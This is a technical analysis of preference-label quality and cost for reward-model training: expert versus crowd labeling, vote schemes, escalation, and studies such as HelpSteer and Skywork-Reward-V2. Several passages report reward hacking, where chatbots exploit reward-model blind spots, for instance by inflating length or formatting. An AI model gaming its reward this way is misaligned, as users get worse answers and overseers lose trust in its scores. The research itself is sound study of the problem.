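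Crowdworkers in this study who claimed a background in English scored no better than those who did not (68.5% versus 69.0%). Hartmann suspects that the platform's category did not make clear that it meant linguistics. A team that pays extra for a credential should therefore test whether the people who hold it label any better.

### Break-even for training a reward model

For training, a label with accuracy p is worth about (2p − 1)² correct ones when errors are random. An expert who labels pairs from scratch with accuracy q is therefore the better buy if

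(2q − 1)² ÷ k > (2p − 1)²

which means that q has to be greater than (1 + √k × (2p − 1)) ÷ 2.

At p = 0.7 and k = 2.5, the expert must be right at least 82% of the time to break even. At k = 7, the required accuracy exceeds 100%, so even a perfect expert is a worse use of the budget. A perfect label is worth 1, while the seven ordinary labels the same money would buy are worth 7 × 0.16 = 1.12. At that price, a perfect expert is the better choice only if ordinary raters are right less than about 69% of the time.

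The table gives the accuracy an expert needs at different price ratios. A dash means that no expert is good enough.

| Ordinary accuracy (p) | k = 1.3 | k = 2.5 | k = 5.6 | k = 7 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 56% | 58% | 62% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 61% | 66% | 74% | 76% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 73% | 82% | 97% | – | – |
| 0.80 | 84% | 97% | – | – | – |
| 0.90 | 96% | – | – | – | – |

To break even with ordinary raters who are right 70% of the time, a super rater at k = 1.3 needs to be only three points more accurate, while the science specialist at k = 5.6 would have to be nearly perfect. But ordinary raters are unlikely to be that accurate on the pairs for which a team would want a scientist. If they do little better than guessing on those pairs, at 55%, the specialist breaks even at 62% accuracy and even the $400 attorney does at 75%.

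The result is therefore more sensitive to p than to the price. The highest k at which a perfect expert breaks even is 1/(2p − 1)², which is 11 at p = 0.65, 6.25 at p = 0.7 and 4 at p = 0.75. A team that knows its raters' accuracy only to within five percentage points can't tell whether a specialist at k = 7 is worth the price. It should probably pay to measure p separately for each subject before it negotiates k.

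Expert review has a lower break-even than expert labeling from scratch. In the running case, a reviewed label is right 84.5% of the time, so it is worth 0.476 of a correct label. Each reviewed label costs 1 + k, so review beats new ordinary labels only if k is below about 2.0. If the expert would be right 92.3% of the time working alone, labeling from scratch beats ordinary labels up to k = 4.5.

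A review is usually quicker than labeling from scratch, but not by enough here. If it takes half as long, it breaks even at an hourly rate 4.0 times the ordinary one, which is still below 4.5. Review is better than labeling from scratch only when the expert earns more than about six times as much as an ordinary annotator, and at that point single ordinary labels are better than both.

All of this assumes that new pairs cost nothing to prepare. Preparation costs favor experts because they apply to every plan and so shrink the relative gap in price. If preparing a pair costs as much as one ordinary label, an expert at k = 7 needs to be right 90% of the time to beat single labels at p = 0.7. Buying ordinary votes until one side leads by two is a better plan than single labels at that preparation cost, and the expert needs to be right about 96% of the time to beat it.

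### Break-even for the accuracy of each label

Some labels must be individually correct, such as those a team uses to measure a model's accuracy. For these labels, the alternative to expert review is more votes on the same pair. One label and one review cost as much as 1 + k votes.

| Price ratio (k) | Votes for the same money | Majority vote, random error | Majority vote, some pairs trapped | One label and a review |
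|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.784 | 0.768 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.845 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.874 | 0.823 | 0.845 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.901 | 0.835 | 0.845 |

With random error, review narrowly beats redundant labels at k = 4 and loses to them at k = 6. If the team instead keeps buying votes until one side leads by two, it also reaches 0.845 accuracy, with an average of 3.45 votes per pair. Review is cheaper than this scheme only if k is below 2.45, which is almost exactly Scale AI's multiplier for intermediate English.

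At k = 2.5, an expert who labels from scratch costs slightly more than collecting two votes and a third if they differ, which takes 2.42 votes on average and is right 78.4% of the time. The expert therefore has to be right more than 78% of the time, slightly less than the 82% required when the labels are for training. The gap between these two requirements is large at k = 7. Voting until one side leads by three takes 6.4 votes on average and is right 92.7% of the time, so an expert who is right 95% of the time is worth paying for if the team needs accurate labels, but not if it needs a large training set.

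### When part of the error is systematic

The trapped-pairs column in the table uses the earlier example, in which raters are right only 30% of the time on 15% of the pairs, so the accuracy of voting levels off at 0.85. If the reviewer is equally good on both kinds of pair, review is better than voting at every price shown.

Better voting schemes narrow the gap but don't close it. Waiting for a lead of three gives 0.839 for 5.4 votes, and waiting for a lead of four gives 0.848 for 7.6, so the reviewer's 0.845 is worth buying up to a k of about 6, compared with 2.45 when all errors were random. No number of votes can match a reviewer who spots the trap, but if the reviewer mostly falls for it too, the break-even drops to a k of about 2.8. The team is paying for someone who makes different mistakes from the annotators, and a senior rater trained on the same instructions may make the same ones.

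The training comparison changes more, because the formula breaks down. It squares 2p − 1, so an accuracy of 0.3 gets the same value as 0.7, when in fact labels at 0.3 teach the model the opposite of the truth. Take a budget of 6,000 ordinary labels, k = 7, and an expert who is right 90% of the time on every pair:

| | 6,000 ordinary labels | 857 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Worth on ordinary pairs, in correct labels | 1,487 | 466 |
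| Worth on trapped pairs, in correct labels | 144, in the wrong direction | 82, in the right direction |

The model learns about three times as much from the ordinary labels on the 85% of pairs without a trap. But it also learns from them to prefer the trap, and buying more of them strengthens that preference. Which plan is better depends on how much harm the trap does. A preference for long answers may be tolerable, but a preference for invented sources probably isn't.

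Mixing ordinary and expert labels can teach the model the right preference on trapped pairs, but it is expensive. Each ordinary label on a trapped pair pushes the model the wrong way by 0.4 on average (2 × 0.3 − 1), and each expert label pushes it back by 0.8. Experts must supply more than a third of the labels on those pairs for the model to learn the right preference. If the team can't tell which pairs are trapped, it has to buy expert labels for a third of the whole dataset, which takes 78% of the budget at k = 7 and 56% at k = 2.5. If it can identify the trapped pairs, it needs expert labels only for those.

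## How label errors reach a reward model

Label errors affect the scores a reward model gives, and those scores later guide a chatbot's training. Random errors mostly shrink the differences between scores, and more data can make up for them. Systematic errors change which responses score highest, and the chatbot then learns to write those responses.

### What random errors do to the scores

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted chance that a person prefers response A equals the share of labels that favor A. If 70% of the labels on a given kind of pair favor the better response, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If all the labels favored the better response, the gap would keep growing as training continued.

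Even careful raters disagree when two responses are close, so the table starts from the gap that careful raters' labels would produce. It then assumes that 30% of those labels are reversed at random, as in the running case.

| Gap without errors | Share of labels for A | Share after 30% random reversals | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 69% | 0.81 |

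The better response still scores higher in every row, but the model can hardly tell a large difference in quality from a moderate one.

This does limited harm if only the order of responses matters, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They also point out that a response in a preference dataset usually appears in just one comparison, whereas a public ranking of 130 chatbots had drawn on 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per chatbot. A reward model therefore has to pool the labels of similar pairs, which works much like a majority vote. With 25 similar pairs at p = 0.7, the gap has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

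Pooling does not help when raters are more accurate about one quality than another. Suppose they pick the response with the correct chemistry 55% of the time and the one with the better layout 90% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.20 for chemistry and 2.20 for layout, so a well-formatted wrong answer outscores a plain correct one. Even if all these errors are random, more labels from the same raters will only confirm the two gaps, while more accurate chemistry labels would widen the chemistry gap.

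### Correcting for a known error rate

A team that knows its raters' error rate can correct the penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the preference pairs with the same kind of penalty. If ε is the chance that a label is reversed, then

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

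Here L is the usual penalty and L′ is the penalty with the two responses swapped. At ε = 0.3 the formula gives 1.75 L − 0.75 L′, which on average equals the penalty from error-free labels. The correction restores the size of the gaps but adds no information. The divisor 1 − 2ε, which equals 2p − 1, shrinks as the labels get noisier, so the formula magnifies chance variation more.

The correction can amplify systematic errors. On the trapped pairs from the earlier example, raters choose the worse response 70% of the time. If the team applies the correction for ε = 0.3 to every pair, the net weight on the better response is 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, and the net weight on the worse one is 1. The model then trains as if every rater had chosen the worse response.

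According to the guide, error rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation, but other estimates are higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports a rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project, and finds more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. A single ε for the whole dataset misses that variation. To address this, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training penalty that depends on the individual pair.

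### Experiments with reversed labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the main early experiment on how label errors affect the chatbot itself. The researchers used a large reward model as the source of "true" preferences. A smaller language model wrote pairs of responses, and the researchers labeled the pairs with a chosen share of errors. They trained the smaller model on those labels with DPO and measured how often the large reward model preferred the smaller model's new responses to its old ones. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue.

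When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, another ten points lowered it by 20 to 30. Training still helped at 45% error but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The 30% error rate in the running case is therefore close to the point where additional errors start to lower the win rate much faster.

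Gao and colleagues also tested two remedies. Keeping the model closer to its starting point did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Dropping the pairs with the least certain labels helped with some kinds of error. They tested three kinds of error, including one that produced more mistakes on close pairs, and all three did about the same damage at equal error rates. None of the three consistently favored a particular feature across pairs.

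Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out how far more data can make up for random reversals. In their simplified model, the trained system stays accurate on new pairs as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of pairs, C is a constant, and γ is larger when examples with the same preferred answer resemble one another more closely. As N grows, the tolerable error rate approaches 50%. Going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 shrinks the last term by a factor of nearly eight. Hard-to-separate preferences are costly, though. Leaving the logarithm aside, γ = 0.1 takes about 49 times as many pairs as γ = 1 for the same tolerance. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter language model, accuracy also fell faster on some datasets than on others.

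The theory covers random reversals and close calls, but newer experiments mostly simulate random reversals. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping a fixed share of labels at random as the standard protocol. A method that passes this test may still fail on labels from real raters, because their mistakes tend to occur on the same kinds of pairs.

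### Errors the chatbot learns to repeat

If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer one log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher. More labels from these raters only make that estimate more precise. A chatbot trained on this reward can keep making its answers longer for as long as the score rises. If each increase in length adds another 0.41, five increases add 2.0, as much as a difference in quality that would lead 88% of careful raters to choose the better answer.

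Random errors can have a similar effect if the reward model memorizes them. The *Optimal Transport* study describes how the chatbot then exploits the reward model's blind spots to score higher without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data show how much a preference for length can distort a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one model on the English pairs and another on pairs in 13 other languages, then tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one and varies the style of each. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct response when that response was concise.

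| Style of the wrong response | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings, bold text and lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The two models were equally good at spotting the error when both responses were short. When the wrong response was long and well formatted, the English model did little better than chance. Redundant labels and the team's strict consensus rules had not prevented the problem. The models may differ for several reasons, since their prompts came from different sources and their raters from different vendors.

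The chatbot trained with the English model nevertheless scored higher on standard tests. Reinforcement learning with that model raised a chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual model raised it only to 69.8. AI judges score these tests and may also favor long answers, so we can't tell from these results whether the chatbot improved or learned to write what similar judges favor.

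Agreement between AI judges can't reveal a bias they share. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each ranked four responses to the same prompt, and their rankings agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.48). But when GPT-4.1 ranked a biased response first and an unbiased one last, Gemini 3 Pro agreed 99.8% of the time.

A team that knows about a bias can sometimes remove it without buying any labels. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) sorts preference pairs into groups by the difference in length between the two responses and balances the data within each group. Narrower groups remove more of the bias. This works because software can measure length, but no equally simple measurement detects a hidden error in a fluent answer.

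### Several labels per item at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset had one rater per response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the more expensive method that replaced it. At least three raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters joined, for an average of 3.41 raters per response. The team kept the three closest scores. The vendor had people review every annotation at least twice and removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and it leaves out about half of all annotations.

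If a review costs as much as a label, this costs roughly as much as ten ordinary labels per item, not counting the discarded work. By the rule of thumb, single labels on ten different items would be worth 1.6 correct labels at p = 0.7, while even a perfect label on one item is worth 1.

Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response. Models built on the same language model scored 66.1 when trained on the original HelpSteer and 73.9 when trained on HH-RLHF, which has over ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 also had newer responses from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. If the single-label raters were right only 60% of the time, ten of their labels would be worth 0.4 correct ones, and the expensive plan would be the better buy.

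The team also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.706 after clearer guidance and quality checks, and to 0.791 after the team dropped the 10% of samples with the widest disagreement.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected preferences between the same responses. Here is what each step did to agreement:

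| Step | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All preference labels | 0.489 |
| Keep the three closest labels, drop the 10% of pairs where these still differ widely | 0.843 |
| Also drop the 22% of pairs whose average rounds to a tie | 0.878 |

Much of the increase in agreement from keeping the three closest of five votes is automatic. If five people chose between A and B by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so the three closest votes would agree perfectly despite being random. The effect is smaller on a six-grade scale, but a high kappa after filtering is still weak evidence that the labels are correct.

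HelpSteer3 kept this method and added specialists for science, code and other languages. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data, which allows a rough comparison. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The pair counts include ties, which the team left out of training.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
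| General raters | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Science and mathematics specialists | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code specialists | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Fluent speakers of other languages | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| The three English sets | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All four sets | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |

The science specialists' pairs did about as well as nearly four times as many from general raters, but probably not because specialists labeled them. The older HelpSteer2-Preference data, also from general raters, did equally well with half as many pairs, so the number of pairs seems to matter little at this scale. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, the specialists' data scored 79.9 and the general raters' data 79.8. These results therefore probably don't justify paying specialists almost four times the ordinary price.

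Training on the code specialists' labels gave poor results on the benchmarks' code questions, with scores of 65.5 on RM-Bench and 54.8 on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was the instructions, which told these raters to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmarks reward only correct code. Even an expert who follows instructions carefully will produce labels that train the model toward the wrong goal if the instructions don't match the intended one.

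Combining all four sets gave a lower RM-Bench score than using only the English sets or only the multilingual set. The raters for the different sets seem to have treated length and formatting differently, so the additional pairs partly contradicted the rest.

### What checking added to 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the largest public test of what better labels are worth. Its team gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from over 40 public sources and tried to find the usable ones in two stages:

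1. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a sample of pairs, which became the "gold" labels.
2. AI judges labeled a larger set, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.
3. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs like those it got wrong. It repeated steps 1 to 3 eight times, which produced about a million pairs.
4. In the second stage, with no further human work, the team filtered the remaining pairs by whether their labels agreed with reward models from the first stage and with AI judges.

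This left 26 million pairs. The next table gives the average benchmark scores of reward models trained on the same pool with different treatment of the labels, measured at the end of the first stage.

| Treatment of the labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2 |
| Filtering by AI judges and a reward model, with no human examples | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

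Adding 12 million unchecked pairs in the second stage almost didn't improve the score further, while adding checked pairs kept raising it. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

According to Im and Li's theory, more data should overcome random errors, so the flat result for unchecked pairs suggests that many of the errors were systematic. The success of reversed labels supports this. People who judged a sample of the pairs that the second-stage filter had reversed agreed with the new label 92% of the time. A label that is wrong 92% of the time is worth 0.71 of a correct one after reversal, but a random label is worth nothing whether or not it is reversed.

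#### What the annotators needed to see

One experiment compared three ways of having people label pairs. The same annotators labeled three similar subsets, and the team added each subset to the same starting data.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the type of task, desired qualities and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
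| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, and 1.1 is not much clearer, but 3.2 is a real improvement. Labels from people who saw only the responses, as ordinary raters usually do, added almost nothing.

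Each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, and the annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Several of the researchers also labeled pairs without pay, so a team that hires everyone would probably pay more. The paper does not give a separate cost for each arrangement. Even if the full procedure cost seven times as much as the bare one, the largest ratio the price range allows, it produced eight times the gain.

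#### The $50,000 example

The paper also includes an example with a budget of $50,000, a tenth of Lambert's figure for a small contract. It assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label with human examples, and $0.01 for a pair that goes through the automatic second stage. The goal is to match the previous best open model, and doing so takes about 290,000 checked pairs.

The paper suggests spending the whole budget on 100,000 human labels, or buying 50,000 human labels, 500,000 AI labels and several million automatic checks. The second plan is over budget, because the human labels and the AI labels would each take $25,000 of the $50,000 budget, and the automatic checks would add $10,000 per million pairs. Buying 50,000 human labels and 240,000 AI labels would cost $37,000 and cover 290,000 pairs, leaving $13,000 for 1.3 million automatic checks.

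The example assumes a large supply of existing pairs to filter. It also doesn't help a team choose between redundant votes and expert review, because the project never compared them. The project instead varied the information that the same annotators had.

#### From the reward model to the chatbot

The better reward model also produced better chatbots. The team ran reinforcement learning with different reward models on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 33.2 over four benchmarks before this training. Its average fell to 31.6 with an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size and rose to 40.9 with the new one. Reinforcement learning with a weak reward model can therefore be worse than skipping it. The new reward model was trained on many more pairs as well as cleaner ones, so label quality explains only part of the difference.

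### Keeping split votes or settling them

When three votes on a pair split 2–1, a team can discard the pair, keep the majority's choice, or train on both sides in proportion to the votes, as the early repeated-labeling studies did. The last option is called a soft label. With it, the penalty is lowest when the reward model scores the majority's choice log 2 ≈ 0.69 above the other response.

If errors are random and p = 0.7, the rule of thumb gives each choice a value:

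| Treatment of 2–1 splits | Worth of three votes, in correct labels | Worth per label |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0.27 | 0.090 |
| Keep the majority's choice | 0.32 | 0.108 |
| Use a soft label | 0.36 | 0.121 |

Dropping split pairs is the worst option because it discards 63% of the pairs, even though the remaining unanimous labels are right 93% of the time. Single labels on different pairs would still be more useful than soft labels, so soft labels are mainly a better way to use votes a team already has.

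Dropping splits also does little about systematic error. In the example with trapped pairs, 86% of the unanimous labels are right, and 83% of the remaining mistakes are on trapped pairs. Filtering by agreement removes the random errors, which the model could have averaged out, and leaves most of the systematic ones.

#### Evidence that agreement carries information

Sun and colleagues give a condition under which a split among raters measures how close two responses are. Suppose each rater always makes the same choice between the responses but has a personal bias in weighing them. If the differences between these biases follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact share of raters who choose response A.

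Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on real preference data, using the four labels per pair in MultiPref. The method ranks small groups of pairs by how strongly the raters agreed and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the pairs with more agreement. Reward models trained this way scored 3.0 points higher than those from standard training on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The method matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs.

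This result supports using redundant votes that already exist but not buying them, because needing 30% fewer pairs doesn't offset the cost of four labels on each. Cheaper signals of preference strength did worse. Asking raters whether a preference was clear or slight added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using their response times did not help.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA weighted each HelpSteer2-Preference pair by the average of its three closest grades, which combines how strongly annotators preferred a response with how much they agreed. A pair that everyone graded "much better" had a weight of 3, and a pair with a mild or mixed preference had a weight of 1. Multiplying the training loss by this weight raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. They had already excluded near-ties, so the experiment supports keeping the strength of a preference but does not test whether to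 keep evenly split pairs.

#### When a split should be settled

A soft label is the wrong target when raters disagree about a fact. If two of three raters accept an invented citation, the soft label favors the response that contains it. Even if two of the three catch it, the model learns a reward gap of only 0.69, although a careful checker would have had no doubt.

The Skywork team's relabeling experiment gives some idea of which disagreements better information can settle. People working without AI tools matched the project's gold labels on 81% of objective pairs, such as factual questions, and on 76% of subjective ones. Combining human curation with AI labeling raised agreement to 87% and 77%, which removed about a third of the disagreement on objective pairs and almost none on subjective pairs. The gold labels came from the same project, which probably favors the combined procedure, but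 that would not explain why the gain was almost entirely on objective pairs.

Resolving disagreements is useful on subjective pairs if the raters are following different standards. The Skywork team found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the reward model irrelevant cues, such as text format. A soft label on a single pair trains the model to score the two responses similarly, but two groups of raters who consistently want different things produce contradictory labels across thousands of pairs. Clearer instructions would help more in that case than soft labels or a vote.

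## Sending only selected items to experts

In the running case, an expert who reviews every label spends 70% of the time on labels that were already right. Escalation avoids much of that work by sending a pair to an expert only when some signal suggests its label is wrong. The simplest signal is disagreement between two ordinary raters.

Suppose two raters label every pair, and an expert who is right 90% of the time labels only the pairs on which they differ, without seeing their choices. At p = 0.7, the pairs divide as follows:

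| What happens | Share of pairs | Share labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters are right | 49% | 49% |
| The raters disagree and the expert decides | 42% | 37.8% |
| Both raters are wrong | 9% | 0% |

Accuracy is therefore 0.868, and the cost per pair is 2 + 0.42k. At k = 7 the cost is 4.94, about the price of five votes, which reach an accuracy of only 0.837. At k = 2.5 it is 3.05, but sending every pair to the expert costs 2.5 and gives an accuracy of 0.90. Sending every pair to the expert is cheaper and more accurate whenever k is below about 3.4.

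Five votes on every pair is a weak baseline, though. If a team votes until one side leads by two on half the pairs and by three on the other half, it reaches 0.886 at about the same cost, 4.94. With purely random errors, escalation beats this kind of voting only when k is below about 5.4, so its useful range is narrow. For training a reward model, escalation is never the best plan if new pairs are free. By the rule of thumb, a pair labeled with escalation is worth 0.54 correct labels. That beats single labels on new pairs only when k is below 3.3, and at those prices expert labels on every pair are even better.

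### Pairs that both raters get wrong

The 9% of pairs on which both raters are wrong never reach the expert, so even a perfect expert could raise accuracy to at most 0.91. Systematic error makes this group larger. In the earlier example, where 15% of pairs contain a trap and raters are right on only 30% of those, both raters are wrong on 11.8% of all pairs. More than 60% of the pairs they both get wrong contain the trap.

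Disagreement is also a poor way to find trapped pairs. Raters disagree as often at an accuracy of 0.3 as at 0.7, so trapped pairs make up 17% of the pairs sent to the expert, barely more than their 15% share of the dataset.

Escalation still compares better with voting here, because extra votes on a trapped pair mostly repeat the mistake, while the expert corrects most of the trapped pairs that are escalated. Escalation reaches an accuracy of 0.845 at a cost of 2 + 0.36k, or 4.55 at k = 7. Voting until one side has a large enough lead takes about 6.9 votes per pair to match that accuracy. If the expert is immune to the trap, escalation costs less for the same accuracy up to a k of about 13.

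### Disagreements that an expert can't settle

The arithmetic assumes that one rater is wrong whenever two disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagree. Raters chose opposite responses, with at least one strong preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers built a list of causes from 100 such pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers then checked it on 50 more. The table gives the main causes, and a pair can have several.

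| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Much of the rest in MultiPref concerned refusals, such as which of two ways of declining a request was better. The percentages are rough because the samples are small and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa about 0.59).

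A specialist's knowledge helps mainly with errors. If 14% to 24% of the escalated pairs contain an error, a team paying k = 7 spends the price of 29 to 50 ordinary labels for each pair on which that knowledge could matter. If raters write short justifications, the team can reduce this cost by escalating only the disagreements in which someone mentions a factual mistake.

### High training loss and low reward margin

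A reward model trained on single labels can help identify pairs for expert review without a second rater. Its margin on a pair is its score for the response the rater chose minus its score for the other. The training loss always falls as the margin rises, so ranking pairs from highest loss to lowest gives the same order as ranking them from lowest margin to highest.

Teams get a different list if they ignore the sign of the margin. The model has no clear preference on pairs with margins near zero, while on pairs with strongly negative margins its preference is the opposite of the rater's. Chen and colleagues' relabeling experiment suggests that the pairs with strongly negative margins are probably the better target for expert review.

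High model loss on a label is good at catching isolated mistakes. If a rater clicks the wrong button on one of 25 similar pairs, the model learns the right pattern from the other 24 and has a high loss on the mislabeled one. This works only if the model has not memorized the mistake, so it is safer to compute the loss with a model that never trained on that pair.

When most annotators make the same mistake on a type of response pair, the reward model's loss can be higher on the correct labels than on the wrong ones. Suppose the model has learned from such pairs that people choose the worse response 70% of the time. A wrong label then has a loss of 0.36, and a correct one has a loss of 1.20. The expert receives the correct labels and confirms them, while the wrong ones stay in the dataset. The Skywork project avoided this by testing its reward model against its human-checked gold labels.

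Low margins also don't reliably identify real differences of opinion. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models give margins as large on pairs where people disagree as on pairs where they agree, even when trained on every individual vote. Models that predict a range of possible rewards for each response distinguished the two kinds of pairs better.

### Disagreement between AI judges

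Asking several AI judges costs far less than asking a second person. Even one judge can give conflicting verdicts, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends showing it every pair of responses twice, in opposite orders. If the verdict flips, the team records a tie or sends the pair to a person. This exposes verdicts that depend on the order, but it won't catch a judge that always favors the longer answer.

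Judges from different companies make a better panel, but they share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

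However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so they were rarely all wrong. A team that sent experts every question on which the models disagreed would have caught nearly all the mistakes, but the experts would also have reviewed many questions that only the weakest models got wrong.

Sending experts only the items on which judges disagree looks less promising when both judges are strong. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had AI models decide whether a summary was faithful to its source article. The models matched the human labels on 70% to 74% of the summaries, and two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, disagreed with each other on 11%. These figures imply that both models contradicted the human label on roughly a fifth of the summaries. Some of those labels were probably wrong, because people agreed with one another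 on only 73%. Even so, sending experts only the 11% would leave most of the possible errors unexamined.

#### Experts on the cases that split the models

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between models to improve the labeling instructions. The task was to sort tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons into 30 categories. Six models from six companies labeled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the instructions. Two education experts then each labeled 60 of the remarks on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers, and wrote down their reasons. This took each expert a little under three hours. Another model then used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions.

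The researchers tested each version of the instructions by having the six models label 4,032 new remarks and comparing their labels with the experts' agreed labels.

| Instructions | Expert time each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Experts edited changes proposed by a model | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about hard cases | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
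| Experts labeled hard cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project, including labeling the test remarks. The rows for editing and answering questions show the best result for each method. The experts' work helped least when they checked a model's proposals, which fits the earlier evidence on reviewers who see an answer first.

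The gain came from turning 120 judgments into rules for thousands of remarks. Correcting only those 120 labels would have affected less than 2% of the 6,595 remarks. Every method used remarks on which the models disagreed, so the study can't show whether 120 random remarks would have worked as well. The experts had also finished months of work on the same categories, and they did the labeling exercise last.

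Disagreement did identify hard cases, since in a separate check on 825 remarks, the majority answer of three models was less accurate the more they disagreed. Even on the categories with the least disagreement, though, the F1 score (which is 1 when every label is right) was only 0.66 with the early instructions and 0.73 with the best ones.

### Choosing by subject

A team can also send all pairs on certain subjects to a specialist. This needs no prior votes and can catch mistakes that every rater and AI judge makes. Suppose the trapped pairs in the earlier example all concern chemistry. The team sends these 15% to an expert at k = 7 and collects two votes on each other pair, plus a third if the two differ. The cost is 3.05 per pair and accuracy is 0.871, compared with 4.55 and 0.845 for escalation on disagreement.

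An item's subject rarely predicts raters' mistakes well. Choosing items for specialists by subject spends money on easy chemistry questions and on pairs that differ only in tone, and it misses an invented source in an answer about travel. To choose subjects sensibly, a team has to measure where its raters do badly.

Law and medicine are plausibly fields where non-specialists would approve wrong answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board, and an AI model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The examiners said one kind of answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and a non-specialist would approve that type of error.

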